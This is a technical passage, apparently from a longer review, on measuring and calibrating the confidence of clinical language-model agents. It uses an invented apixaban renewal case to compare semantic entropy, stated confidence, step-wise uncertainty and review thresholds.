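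Some newer products, called decision models, return a probability for every option directly. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 of them on 1,273 questions, partly to check whether a model gives the same probabilities when it sees the same question again. A fixed threshold depends on this consistency. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), several current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, often gave probabilities exactly on the boundary between two calibration bins, which suggests the figures were rounded. If many cases share a score of exactly 0.9, moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 would flag all of them.

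### The probability of a word and the probability of a disease

A token probability of 0.7 for "5 mg" doesn't mean that 70 per cent of similar patients should take 5 mg. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested the equivalent assumption for diagnosis, using the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians who reviewed the charts found that 43 per cent had sepsis, 16 per cent an arrhythmia and 11 per cent congestive heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, to answer A if the patient had the disease or B if not. They used the probability of "A" relative to "B" as the estimated probability of disease.

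The estimates had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Asking the models to state a percentage gave 0.51. An ordinary classifier trained on the same measurements did better on all three conditions.

The token estimates all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition. Their calibration error for sepsis was still only 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the trained classifier, probably because a constant of about a third is not far from the overall rate of 43 per cent. The estimates were tolerable as an average for the ward, but they varied too little to be of any use in deciding which patients had sepsis.

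A language model learns which words tend to follow others, so its probability of "yes" depends on how similar texts continue and on how the question is phrased. A pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before further test results arrive. It is a frequency among patients, so a system needs to learn from patients whose outcomes are known to estimate it. The trained classifier had learned from such patients at the same hospital, which gave it a considerable advantage. When Gao and colleagues fed the language models' activations into a classifier of this kind, it did nearly as well on sepsis as the original classifier. The activations apparently contained useful information that the answer tokens did not convey.

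The two 2025 studies are compatible. An exam question has one correct answer, which the model may have learned from textbooks, and the model's token probabilities partly reflect how well it learned that answer. It can't have learned from textbooks whether a particular patient has sepsis, or whether the apixaban patient's missing creatinine is above 1.5. For the creatinine, the clinic would do better to use the share of high results among its own patients of that age and weight, or to order the test.

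### Confidence stated in words or numbers

Any model that returns text can also give its confidence, using a few extra tokens. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares three formats: one number for the chosen answer, a short list of candidates with a probability for each, and probabilities that add up to 1 across all the candidates, including "none of the above". A single number is the easiest to read, but the model may produce it by considering only the answer it has already chosen. With the last format, the apixaban agent would have to divide its confidence between 5 mg, 2.5 mg and other options.

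The typical failure is a score that is always high. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, the models' median stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100, usually in multiples of five. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no relation between stated certainty and accuracy (the highest correlation was 0.124), and the models gave 88.4 per cent of their worst errors with high confidence. The share was 61.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100 per cent for Grok. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between them, which suggests that a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another.

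Changing the prompt also changes the score. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* asked models how likely a patient's seizures were to have begun in each of several brain regions, and computed confidence from the spread of those figures. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised average confidence by about 14 per cent, and examples with an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised it by 21 per cent. A hospital that improves its prompt could therefore push many cases past a fixed threshold without any change in its patients, and would have to reset the threshold.

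Asking a model afterwards how sure it is of its answer is unreliable. When Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked only for its probability, the models barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones and tended to favour their own wrong answers. A follow-up prompt such as "How sure are you that 5 mg is right?" would probably add little.

Training can help models recognise uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise hospital records that left the diagnosis uncertain. The best model without special training had an accuracy of 0.057, while models trained on examples of diagnostic uncertainty scored between 0.594 and 0.658. The trained models still got at least a third of the cases wrong, and a hospital can use this approach only with a model it can retrain.

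### Agreement among repeated samples

An agent can also put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. This works with any model, as long as the settings allow some randomness. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. At a temperature of 0 the answers are nearly always identical, so their agreement doesn't show how sure the model is.

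Suppose ten samples for the apixaban patient recommend 5 mg six times, 2.5 mg three times and stopping the drug once. The simplest agreement score is the share of the most common answer, here 0.6. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) reported an early medical test, which drew 41 answers to each exam question from Google's Flan-PaLM and withheld the model's answer where agreement was lowest. When answers to 45 per cent of the questions were withheld, the model was right on 82.5 per cent of the rest.

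Multiple-choice answers are simple to count, but free-text answers can give the same recommendation in different words. A program that compares wording would count "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and "continue the 5 mg dose, morning and evening" as two answers. Semantic entropy, a method Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. It builds on earlier work by Kuhn and others, and many later methods copy it or use it as a baseline.

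One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. A language model judges entailment with the original question as context, because "keep the current dose" and "5 mg twice daily" are equivalent only for a patient who already takes that dose.

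The entropy is then

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in a group, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. If the supplier doesn't release token probabilities, P(c | x) is simply the share of samples in the group. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well.

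For the ten apixaban samples, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and 0.90 nats equals 1.30 bits. The maximum for three answers is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, reached when each answer has a third of the samples, so the score of 0.90 is high.

The entropy depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. *Calibrated?* (2026) groups medical answers with a prompt that puts recommendations together if they name the same drug. Under that rule, the answers recommending 5 mg and 2.5 mg of apixaban would form one group of nine, and the entropy would drop to 0.33, even though the dose is the most important difference for this patient. An overly strict rule splits answers that should be together. "5 mg twice daily for 90 days" entails "5 mg twice daily", but not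 the reverse, so a strict program would count two answers where a clinician sees one dose. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar error, in which the program separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year. For prescriptions, a developer could avoid both problems by extracting the drug, dose and frequency from each answer and comparing those fields.

Uncertainty is even harder to measure when the answer is a list of diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) samples several lists, groups all their diagnoses by meaning, and divides the entropy across the groups by the maximum for that number of groups to give a score from 0 to 1. This score reflects the length of the lists as well as disagreement between them. If every sample contained the same three diagnoses, each would make up a third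 of the total and the score would be 1, even though the samples agreed completely.

### What sampling finds and what it misses

In the original tests, Farquhar and colleagues had models from 2023 answer each question ten times, using five question sets that covered trivia, biology, arithmetic and general knowledge. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The method targets what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the correct mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one.

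Entropy does not detect an error that the model repeats every time. In the version of the apixaban case where the patient has just started ritonavir, a model that has not learned about the interaction may recommend 5 mg in all ten samples. The entropy is then zero, the same as for ten correct answers. When the creatinine is missing, a model that always assumes normal kidney function would also score zero. Small samples can also miss variation. If the model gives a different dose 10 per cent of the time, that dose will be absent from all ten samples in 35 per cent of cases (0.9¹⁰).

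Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested the method on 706 questions about medical images, sampling 15 answers to each. GPT-4o was right on 51.7 per cent of the questions, and on 76.3 per cent of the 334 that remained after the researchers discarded those with an entropy above 0.3. For GPT-4.1, 499 questions remained, and its accuracy on them was 13.5 percentage points higher than on the full set.

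Much of that improvement came from leaving out the hard questions. GPT-4o kept only 11 of the 125 questions about abnormalities, which are the closest to diagnosis, and got 4 of them right. For CT images from the hospital's own collection, it kept 5 of 60 questions, and accuracy fell from 35 to 20 per cent. In one example, the model wrongly called an MRI scan "noncontrast" in every sample, giving an entropy of zero.

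Wienholt and colleagues used base-10 logarithms, which would give the apixaban samples a score of 0.39 instead of 0.90. Their stricter threshold of 0.3 would flag the case, but their looser one of 0.6 would not. A clinic that copied the 0.6 threshold but computed entropy with natural logarithms would flag the case. Readers need to know the base of the logarithm and the number of samples to interpret an entropy threshold.

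The radiology system took about six seconds and 72 cents per question. Of that, 61 cents went on comparing every answer with every other in both directions, which takes 210 checks for 15 samples. Comparing each new answer with one member of each group, as in the original method, would take far fewer checks.

Questions designed to mislead are a harder test. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 of them for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, each with a familiar pattern that points to the wrong answer. In one, the details suggest that a patient on a blood thinner has a brain haemorrhage, but the question states that the patient has no brain. Just over half of the questions let the respondent choose to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66 per cent, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent.

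The researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days for variation, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. Every leading model was overconfident. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on 45 per cent and reliably wrong, with at most 4 correct answers in 15, on 40 per cent. The models were the best available in late 2024, and newer ones may avoid these particular errors. The score would still have a weakness, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer also scores high on agreement.

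Scoring a single answer can also work as well as sampling several. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), a score based on the probabilities at the first token of one answer had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among several answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. The test used small models and short factual questions, in which the first token often decides the answer. In a drafted prescription, the first token is more likely to be "continue" or the name of the drug. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) also reduces computation, by training a small classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations. Like AU-Probe, it needs access to those activations.

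### Disagreement among different models

Repeated samples from one model share its gaps in knowledge, so the method extends naturally to asking models from different developers. In the ritonavir case, one model may recommend 5 mg every time while another, which has learned the interaction, recommends 2.5 mg every time. Each model's answers have zero entropy, so the disagreement appears only when the answers are pooled.

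The agent needs only the models' text, but the cost rises with each model, and the hospital has to send the patient's data to every supplier. A weak second model also causes false alarms, since its errors look like disagreement. A more serious problem is that the models can share a mistake. Developers train them on much of the same text, so a common misconception or an outdated guideline can lead all of them to the same wrong dose. Wienholt and colleagues think checks across models may help with confident errors but are unlikely to eliminate them. For a very low error rate, they would restrict the system to a closed set of vetted answers, such as those in a guideline database.

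### Confidence compared with the evidence

None of the methods so far checks whether the record supports the answer. The apixaban agent could be 90 per cent confident in 5 mg, and give the same answer in ten samples, without having seen any measure of kidney function. A simple check would list the facts the dose depends on and look for a dated source for each, much as Vera Zúñiga's program does with quotations. It would raise a flag if the agent was highly confident but there was no dated creatinine result.

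A group led by the physician Leo Anthony Celi at MIT has proposed a broader design of this kind, called BODHI, which MIT News describes in *How to create “humble” AI*. One part, the Epistemic Virtue Score, is meant to keep the system's confidence in line with the uncertainty and complexity of the case. If its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system pauses and requests a particular test or piece of patient history, or recommends a specialist. *Beyond overconfidence* sets out the principles behind the design.

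According to The Brighter Side's *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*, the system's model first analyses the case internally and then writes a reply shaped by that analysis. A grid determines the type of reply from the model's confidence and the complexity of the case. According to the project's own page, *BODHI Framework*, a routine case with high confidence goes ahead with monitoring, while a complex one also calls for alternatives. Low confidence leads to clarifying questions, or to a human expert if the stakes are high. The apixaban renewal without a creatinine would ideally produce a clarifying question. But if the grid uses a confidence number stated by the model, that number will tend to be too high, and the renewal could go ahead with monitoring.

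Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026) tested the framework from *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* on 200 difficult cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of health conversations. They used two small OpenAI models and ran each case five times. The share of replies with appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8 to 97.3 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0 to 73.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Overall reply quality rose by 16.6 and 2.2 percentage points, respectively.

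The prompts clearly change the models' behaviour, but they may not make the models better at recognising uncertainty, because a model that asks a question in 97 per cent of cases is hardly selective about when to ask. GPT-4o-mini asked many more questions but gained little in quality, which also suggests that asking more does not by itself improve the answer much.

### Telling missing facts, equipoise and ignorance apart

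The table shows invented results for ten samples in each of three versions of the apixaban case, and for ten more after the agent has added information.

| Version of the case | Ten samples | Entropy (nats) | Information added | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine missing | 5 mg six times, 2.5 mg three times, stop once | 0.90 | Creatinine of 1.1 | 5 mg ten times |
| Brain haemorrhage last year, record complete | Continue five times, stop five times | 0.69 | Label and guideline text | Continue five times, stop five times |
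| Ritonavir started, interaction unknown to the model | 5 mg ten times | 0 | Label text on interactions | 2.5 mg ten times |

The entropy, like any single score, doesn't show why a model is unsure, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A model's output can also include a written reason, such as "no recent creatinine", which a clinician can check against the record.

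The sampled answers contain information that their entropy leaves out. A split between 5 mg and 2.5 mg suggests that a dosing criterion is unresolved, whereas a split between continuing and stopping suggests a balance of risks. An agent should therefore show the clinician the competing answers along with the score. Disagreement between models can reveal a gap in one model's knowledge if another model has that knowledge, but models may also disagree because a fact is missing or because two options are reasonable. The most direct way to find a missing fact is to check the evidence against a list of required facts, but the list must be right. If it omits interacting drugs, the check will miss the problem in the ritonavir case.

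Adding information and sampling again gives a better indication of why the answers disagree. If they converge once the creatinine is on file, a fact was missing. If they change after the agent retrieves the drug label, the model lacked knowledge. If they stay split with a complete record and the relevant guidance, that is consistent with equipoise, but a model that misreads the guidance would also produce a split. The procedure at least doubles the number of samples, and it can't be reserved for scores above zero, because the ritonavir case would then never be rechecked. For drugs as dangerous as apixaban, the agent should look up interactions before every renewal, however confident it is.

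## Combining uncertainty across the steps of an agent's work

A confidence score for the final answer alone doesn't account for errors in earlier steps. To renew a patient's apixaban prescription, an agent has to find the patient, read the age and weight, retrieve the creatinine, check the medication list, apply the dose rule and write the order. Suppose it opens another patient's laboratory results by mistake and reads a creatinine of 1.1. It then applies the dose rule correctly and gets 5 mg. A score for the dose alone would probably show high confidence, because the mistake happened earlier, when the agent retrieved the creatinine.

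### How errors accumulate

If an agent takes ten steps, each right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right in about 82 per cent of its runs (0.98¹⁰). With 50 steps, the figure is about 36 per cent.

Accurate confidence at every step doesn't guarantee an accurate figure for the whole run, because errors in real runs are seldom independent. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step agent that gets each step right half the time. A confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25. But if a single coin toss decides both steps and both need heads, the agent succeeds in half its runs. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, it never succeeds.

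For ten steps at 98 per cent accuracy each, the range is narrower. The share of runs that are right is 80 per cent if no run contains more than one error, and 98 per cent if all the errors fall in the same runs. Clinical work is probably closer to the second pattern, since an agent that has opened the wrong record will get several later steps wrong too. Lin and colleagues measured this clustering in a simulated household. For both models they tested there, multiplying the accuracies of the steps underestimated the accuracy of runs longer than a few steps. In chains of questions, they found clustering in only one of four conditions, and it was weak.

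Multiplication can still be too optimistic if the inputs are the agent's own confidence figures, which are usually too high. It also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that notices a failed database query and repeats it. When that assumption holds, the exact method is to multiply together each step's chance of being right given that all the earlier steps were right. Developers can estimate those chances only from runs that someone has checked step by step, and fewer runs are still free of errors at later steps.

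### A run as a chain of actions, observations and states

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a general formulation that also covers what the agent learns along the way. A run starts with a task specification, E₀, and a first request, O₀. At turn i the agent takes an action, Aᵢ, such as a database query, a question to the clinic or a prescription. The state, Eᵢ, consists of the log of the run, which the agent can read, and the underlying databases, which it can see only through queries. The agent then receives an observation, Oᵢ, such as a laboratory result or a reply. Total uncertainty is a sum over the turns:

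U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

The term before the sum covers ambiguity in the task and the request. Inside the brackets, the action term measures how unsure the agent is about what to do next, and the observation term measures how unpredictable the response is. The equation is exact when U is entropy.

None of the terms can be negative, so the total can never fall, even when the agent does something sensible. Suppose again that 30 per cent of patients like this one have a high creatinine. One agent writes "5 mg" straight away, with an action uncertainty of 0.1 bits (an invented figure). Another looks up the creatinine, with the same action uncertainty. The result could be high or normal, which adds 0.88 bits, and the dose then follows from the rule, which adds nothing more. Leaving out the starting term, which is the same for both, the total is 0.1 bits for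 the agent that guessed and 0.98 for the one that checked. But the uncertainty about the right dose is still 0.88 bits after the guess and 0 after the check. The sum correctly measures how unpredictable the run was, but it would flag the safer agent.

Oh and colleagues propose a correction for turns in which the agent queries a tool or asks the user something. If the record supports the action, the turn's uncertainty counts as negative, by the amount of information the response provides about the original request. If the creatinine result counts as −0.88 bits, the agent that checked scores −0.88 and the one that guessed still scores 0.1, so the agent that checked correctly ranks as less uncertain. The researchers offer this as a prototype, and their experiments cover only existing scores. The correction would need a reliable way to classify actions and to measure information in free text,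 which they acknowledge is hard.

The observation term is also hard to estimate. In the paper's experiments, a second language model played the customer, which made the real probabilities of the customer's messages available. The agent's estimates differed markedly from them. A clinical agent's model has no better basis for estimating the probability of a given laboratory result.

### Summing, averaging or taking the worst step

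Developers usually combine the uncertainties of a run's steps into one number by adding them, averaging them or taking the highest. The table applies these methods to three invented runs, using each step's chance of error as its uncertainty. The last column assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

| Run | Sum | Average | Worst step | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
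| Ten steps with a 2% chance of error each | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Twenty steps with a 2% chance of error each | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 67% |
| Nine steps at 0.1% and one at 20% | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.20 | 79% |

The average barely distinguishes the three runs, although one of them fails a third of the time. The worst step identifies the run with a single weak point but ignores the number of steps. The sum does reflect the number of steps, and if uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the chance of being right, adding the uncertainties is equivalent to multiplying the chances. But the sum doesn't show which step is most uncertain, and it penalises an agent for every extra check.

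For a clinician, the worst step is probably the most useful of the three because it identifies a specific step to review. But it can also mislead. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent may be unsure at a step simply because several actions are equally good. For example, reading the medication list before or after the weight makes no difference to the apixaban dose, but choosing which to read first could still be the most uncertain step of the run.

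All three methods also ignore how the steps relate to each other. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) examined failed runs and found that the step with the highest estimated anomaly was typically one where the agent was repeating itself without making progress. An agent could query the laboratory database four times for the same missing creatinine result and be confident each time, but counting repeated queries would reveal the problem.

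### Tests on customer service and web research

Oh and colleagues tested three existing scores on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers of a shop or a phone company. The scores were token log-probability, token entropy and stated confidence, each averaged over the whole run. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 attempted 114 tasks in each setting. The AUROC for predicting success or failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, so some scores were no better than guessing. GPT-4.1's stated confidence on the phone tasks predicted best, and Kimi's token scores on the shop tasks predicted worst. Kimi succeeded at 96.5 per cent of the phone tasks, so its figures there depend on about four failures.

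On the phone tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so growing confidence was not a sign that the agent would succeed. This is a warning for clinical use, although the test was not medical. The test also did not evaluate the full sum over turns, because the scores were averages and covered only the agent's actions.

Averaging may partly explain the weak results. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, recorded the confidence that five open models stated at every step of long web research tasks. Confidence at the last step predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85, and using the average, minimum or maximum confidence over the run did no better. Halfway through the run, none of the basic scores had an AUROC above 0.60. The agents often changed their line of search, so their confidence at the midpoint frequently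 referred to one they later dropped.

This weakens the case against scoring only the last step. The model has the whole log when it states its final confidence, so it can take earlier doubts into account. But it can't allow for a mistake that doesn't show in the log, such as a laboratory result that has no name on it and belongs to another patient. The final confidence figures were also far too high as probabilities, averaging 65 per cent when the agents succeeded in 31 per cent of runs.

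A score at the end may also come too late if the agent has already sent a prescription. An agent that has only searched the web has changed nothing, so it can start again and lose only time. Li and colleagues found that restarting after a finished run with low confidence worked better than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps. On command-line tasks, where actions change files and settings, confidence at the midpoint was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. For the apixaban renewal, a reasonable design would let the agent finish its draft but block it from sending anything until the draft has been scored.

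### HetMedAgent's combined score

*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, a clinical system that combines signals from several stages of its work. One specialist model reads a heart ultrasound report, and another reads an image of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Each writes a short finding. A general language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, combines the findings with the patient's history and writes its reasoning in steps. It then estimates whether the patient will be admitted for heart disease within 180 days, whether the cause will be heart failure, and whether the stay will last six days or more.

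The system calculates three quantities:

confidence gap = 1 − the highest specialist confidence

disagreement = the average over specialists of 1 − (1 + s)/2

incoherence = 1 − the average similarity between consecutive reasoning steps

A specialist's confidence is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. To compare two texts, a program turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. In the disagreement formula, s is the similarity between the two specialists' findings. With more than two specialists, the program averages over each one's comparisons with the others. The uncertainty score is the unweighted average of the three quantities, and a case goes to a clinician if the score exceeds 0.5.

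Suppose the specialists have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4 and the incoherence is 0.3. The confidence gap is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the score is

(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 0.27

The system therefore raises no flag, although a disagreement of 0.4 is well above the average of 0.279 that Wang and colleagues measured. The gap would still be 0.1 if the second specialist's confidence were 0.1 instead of 0.6. The system raises a flag only if the three quantities add up to more than 1.5. With a gap of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.4, the incoherence would have to exceed 1, which requires consecutive reasoning steps to have a negative average similarity. One confident specialist can thus practically rule out a flag, however unsure the other is. A separate limit on each quantity would avoid this, but it would also raise more flags.

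The quantities also only loosely measure what their names suggest. An ultrasound report and an ECG describe different aspects of the heart, so correct findings from the two can have low similarity. Two findings that differ only in one crucial number could be rated nearly identical. Reasoning that repeats the same wrong claim at every step would appear perfectly coherent. The score also doesn't include GPT-4o's confidence in its own final estimate.

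### What the flags found

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 613 heart cases from 514 patients. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, it flagged 114 cases, or 18.6 per cent. Across the three tasks, F1 was on average 1.47 times as high on the unflagged cases as on the flagged ones. In a second run, the threshold changed as cases came in, and the system flagged 97 cases. The table gives that run's results by task.

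| Task | F1, unflagged cases | F1, flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Admission within 180 days | 0.890 | 0.543 |
| Heart failure as the cause | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| Length of stay | 0.783 | 0.463 |

The flags clearly picked out harder cases. All three signals contributed, because leaving out any one narrowed the difference between flagged and unflagged cases. The confidence gap contributed most, but it was less effective alone than combined with the other two. The versions with different signals flagged different numbers of cases, from 63 to 97, so comparing them doesn't isolate the quality of the signals. Many errors also remained in the unflagged cases, especially for length of stay. All three tasks are forecasts about hospital admissions, so the results provide little evidence about treatment recommendations.

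### A threshold that follows clinicians' decisions

In the second run, the system adjusted the threshold after every review:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.001 × (1 − 2m)

Here m is 1 if the clinician changes the recommendation and 0 if the clinician accepts it. The threshold rises by 0.001 after an acceptance, so the system flags slightly fewer cases, and falls by 0.001 after a change.

If clinicians change a share p of the flagged recommendations, the threshold moves by an average of 0.001 × (1 − 2p) per review. When p is below one half, the threshold rises and clinicians review only the more uncertain cases. If those cases are also more often wrong, p rises too. When p is above one half, the threshold falls and clinicians also review easier cases. The threshold therefore settles where clinicians change half of the recommendations they review.

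No one chose that balance on clinical grounds. Suppose clinicians correct 5 of every 100 flagged apixaban renewals. Many clinics would consider that worth the effort, but the rule would raise the threshold by 0.09 over those 100 reviews and stop flagging some of the cases. The system also does not weight cases by severity, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a correction that prevents a haemorrhage moves the threshold as far as a correction to the length of a prescription.

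If the step sizes were unequal, the threshold would settle at a different point. For example, if each acceptance raised the threshold by 0.001 and each change lowered it by 0.009, it would settle where clinicians change one in ten flagged recommendations. A hospital could choose the step sizes separately for each kind of decision.

The rule also updates the threshold only from cases that someone reviews, so an error in an unflagged case never lowers it. A hurried clinician who accepts every recommendation without having checked them carefully would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 in 100 reviews, and the system would then flag fewer cases for review.

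The experiment could not reveal such problems because Wang and colleagues replaced clinicians with a simulated reviewer, which used the known outcomes to correct every error and never changed a correct answer. The run was also too short to show where the threshold would settle, since 97 reviews can move it by at most 0.097. The threshold must have been above 0.5 at some point, because otherwise the system would have flagged at least the original 114 cases. So by then the simulated reviewer had accepted more recommendations than it had changed.

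### Flags without a numerical threshold

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, modelled on hospital hierarchies. The system has no numerical threshold. Language model agents take roles such as nurse, pharmacist or cardiologist and work in up to three tiers. Each agent returns a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence from 0 to 1, its reasoning, and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. If any agent in a tier raises a flag, or the tier as a whole decides to escalate, the system proposes sending the case to the next tier, which can accept or refuse. In the tests, the second tier accepted 85.0 per cent of the cases proposed from the first, and the third accepted 70.1 per cent of those proposed from the second.

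The agents report confidence, but no formula turns it into a flag. Kim and colleagues found that the system asked for human review more often when the final agent was more confident. The system had rated most cases with confidence above about 0.9 as high or critical risk. Unlike HetMedAgent's average, this approach lets a pharmacist agent send a renewal to a person because the drug is dangerous and the creatinine result is missing, even if the agent is sure that 5 mg is the usual dose.

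If the system raises too many flags, a hospital has no setting to adjust, so staff have to rewrite the agents' instructions and test them again. The rule that one flag is enough also increases false alarms. If each of three agents wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe cases, independently of the others, 27 per cent of safe cases will receive at least one flag. The next tier can reject false alarms, but it can also reject a justified flag.

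The first tier matters most, because a case that no agent flags there never reaches the other tiers. When Kim and colleagues removed agents tier by tier on a test of harmful medical requests, safety fell most without the first tier. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked nearly as well as using them in every tier.

Six doctors also reviewed the system's work on 20 triage scenarios. With their feedback, its correct answers rose from 8 to 12, and no correct answer became wrong. The doctors agreed moderately on whether each case had needed human review (the reliability of their average rating was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). They did not agree at all on whether the system had identified and dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10).

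## Testing whether confidence scores match error rates

A clinic that reviews only the recommendations with confidence below 0.9 relies on the rest being right at least 90% of the time. It can check this on past cases with known answers. The check is reliable only if those answers are correct and future patients resemble past ones, and either condition can fail in medicine.

### Measures of calibration

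The usual procedure sorts answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins that are each 0.1 wide. An analyst then calculates the average confidence in each bin and the share of answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence. Points lie on the diagonal when calibration is perfect and below it when confidence is too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, so a bin of five can look as important as a bin of five hundred.

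Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins b, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total number of answers. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any one bin.

The Brier score doesn't use bins:

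Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for all of these measures. The table shows two of them for the 100 invented apixaban renewals in which every correct renewal scored above every wrong one. Each confidence value has its own bin.

| Stated confidence | Renewals | Share correct | Gap | Added to ECE | Added to Brier score |
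|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.0008 |
| 0.92 | 12 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.110 | 0.1016 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.0648 |
| All | 100 | 0.80 | | 0.207 | 0.167 |

A constant confidence of 0.80 would do better on both measures, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.160, even though it can't distinguish wrong renewals from correct ones. Once confidences are calibrated, however, the Brier score improves as they better separate the two groups. It would fall to 0 if every correct renewal had a confidence of 1 and every wrong one had a confidence of 0. On average, a model gets its best Brier score by giving the true probability that it is correct in each case.

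Some models return a probability for every option. The Brier score then adds up the squared errors across them and ranges from 0 to 2. For example, an agent might give 0.7 to 5 mg, 0.2 to 2.5 mg and 0.1 to stopping the drug. The score is 0.14 if 5 mg is right and 1.14 if 2.5 mg is right.

### What bins and averages can hide

With ten bins of equal width, the renewals at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92 all fall into the top bin. Its average confidence is 0.96 and 87 per cent of its answers are right, which looks like mild overconfidence. Grouping them hides the twelve errors at 0.92 and lowers the ECE from 0.207 to 0.157, although no answer or score has changed.

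Language models make this problem worse because they tend to state confidence as one of a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the confidence that GPT-5.2 stated on general exam questions, which was mostly at values such as 90, 95 and 100. The paper reports that the ECE differed by up to about 13 per cent between 10 bins and 20, because moving a bin boundary slightly shifts a large block of answers into another bin.

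One alternative is to put the same number of answers in every bin. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models across patient subgroups, the average ECE was 0.076 with equal-count bins and 0.069 with equal-width bins, and the two methods ranked the subgroups almost identically. The choice made a much larger difference in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), which rescaled the confidence of models that answer yes-or-no and similar questions about medical images. After rescaling, the calibration error was 0.038 with equal-width bins and 0.109 with equal-count bins.

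Adding more bins introduces another error because each bin holds fewer answers. If a bin holds five answers with a confidence of 0.9, the closest possible accuracies are 0.8 and 1.0, so even a perfectly calibrated model will show a gap of at least 0.1. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that binned estimates contain a bias of this kind, which becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so doubling the bins would require eight times as many cases.

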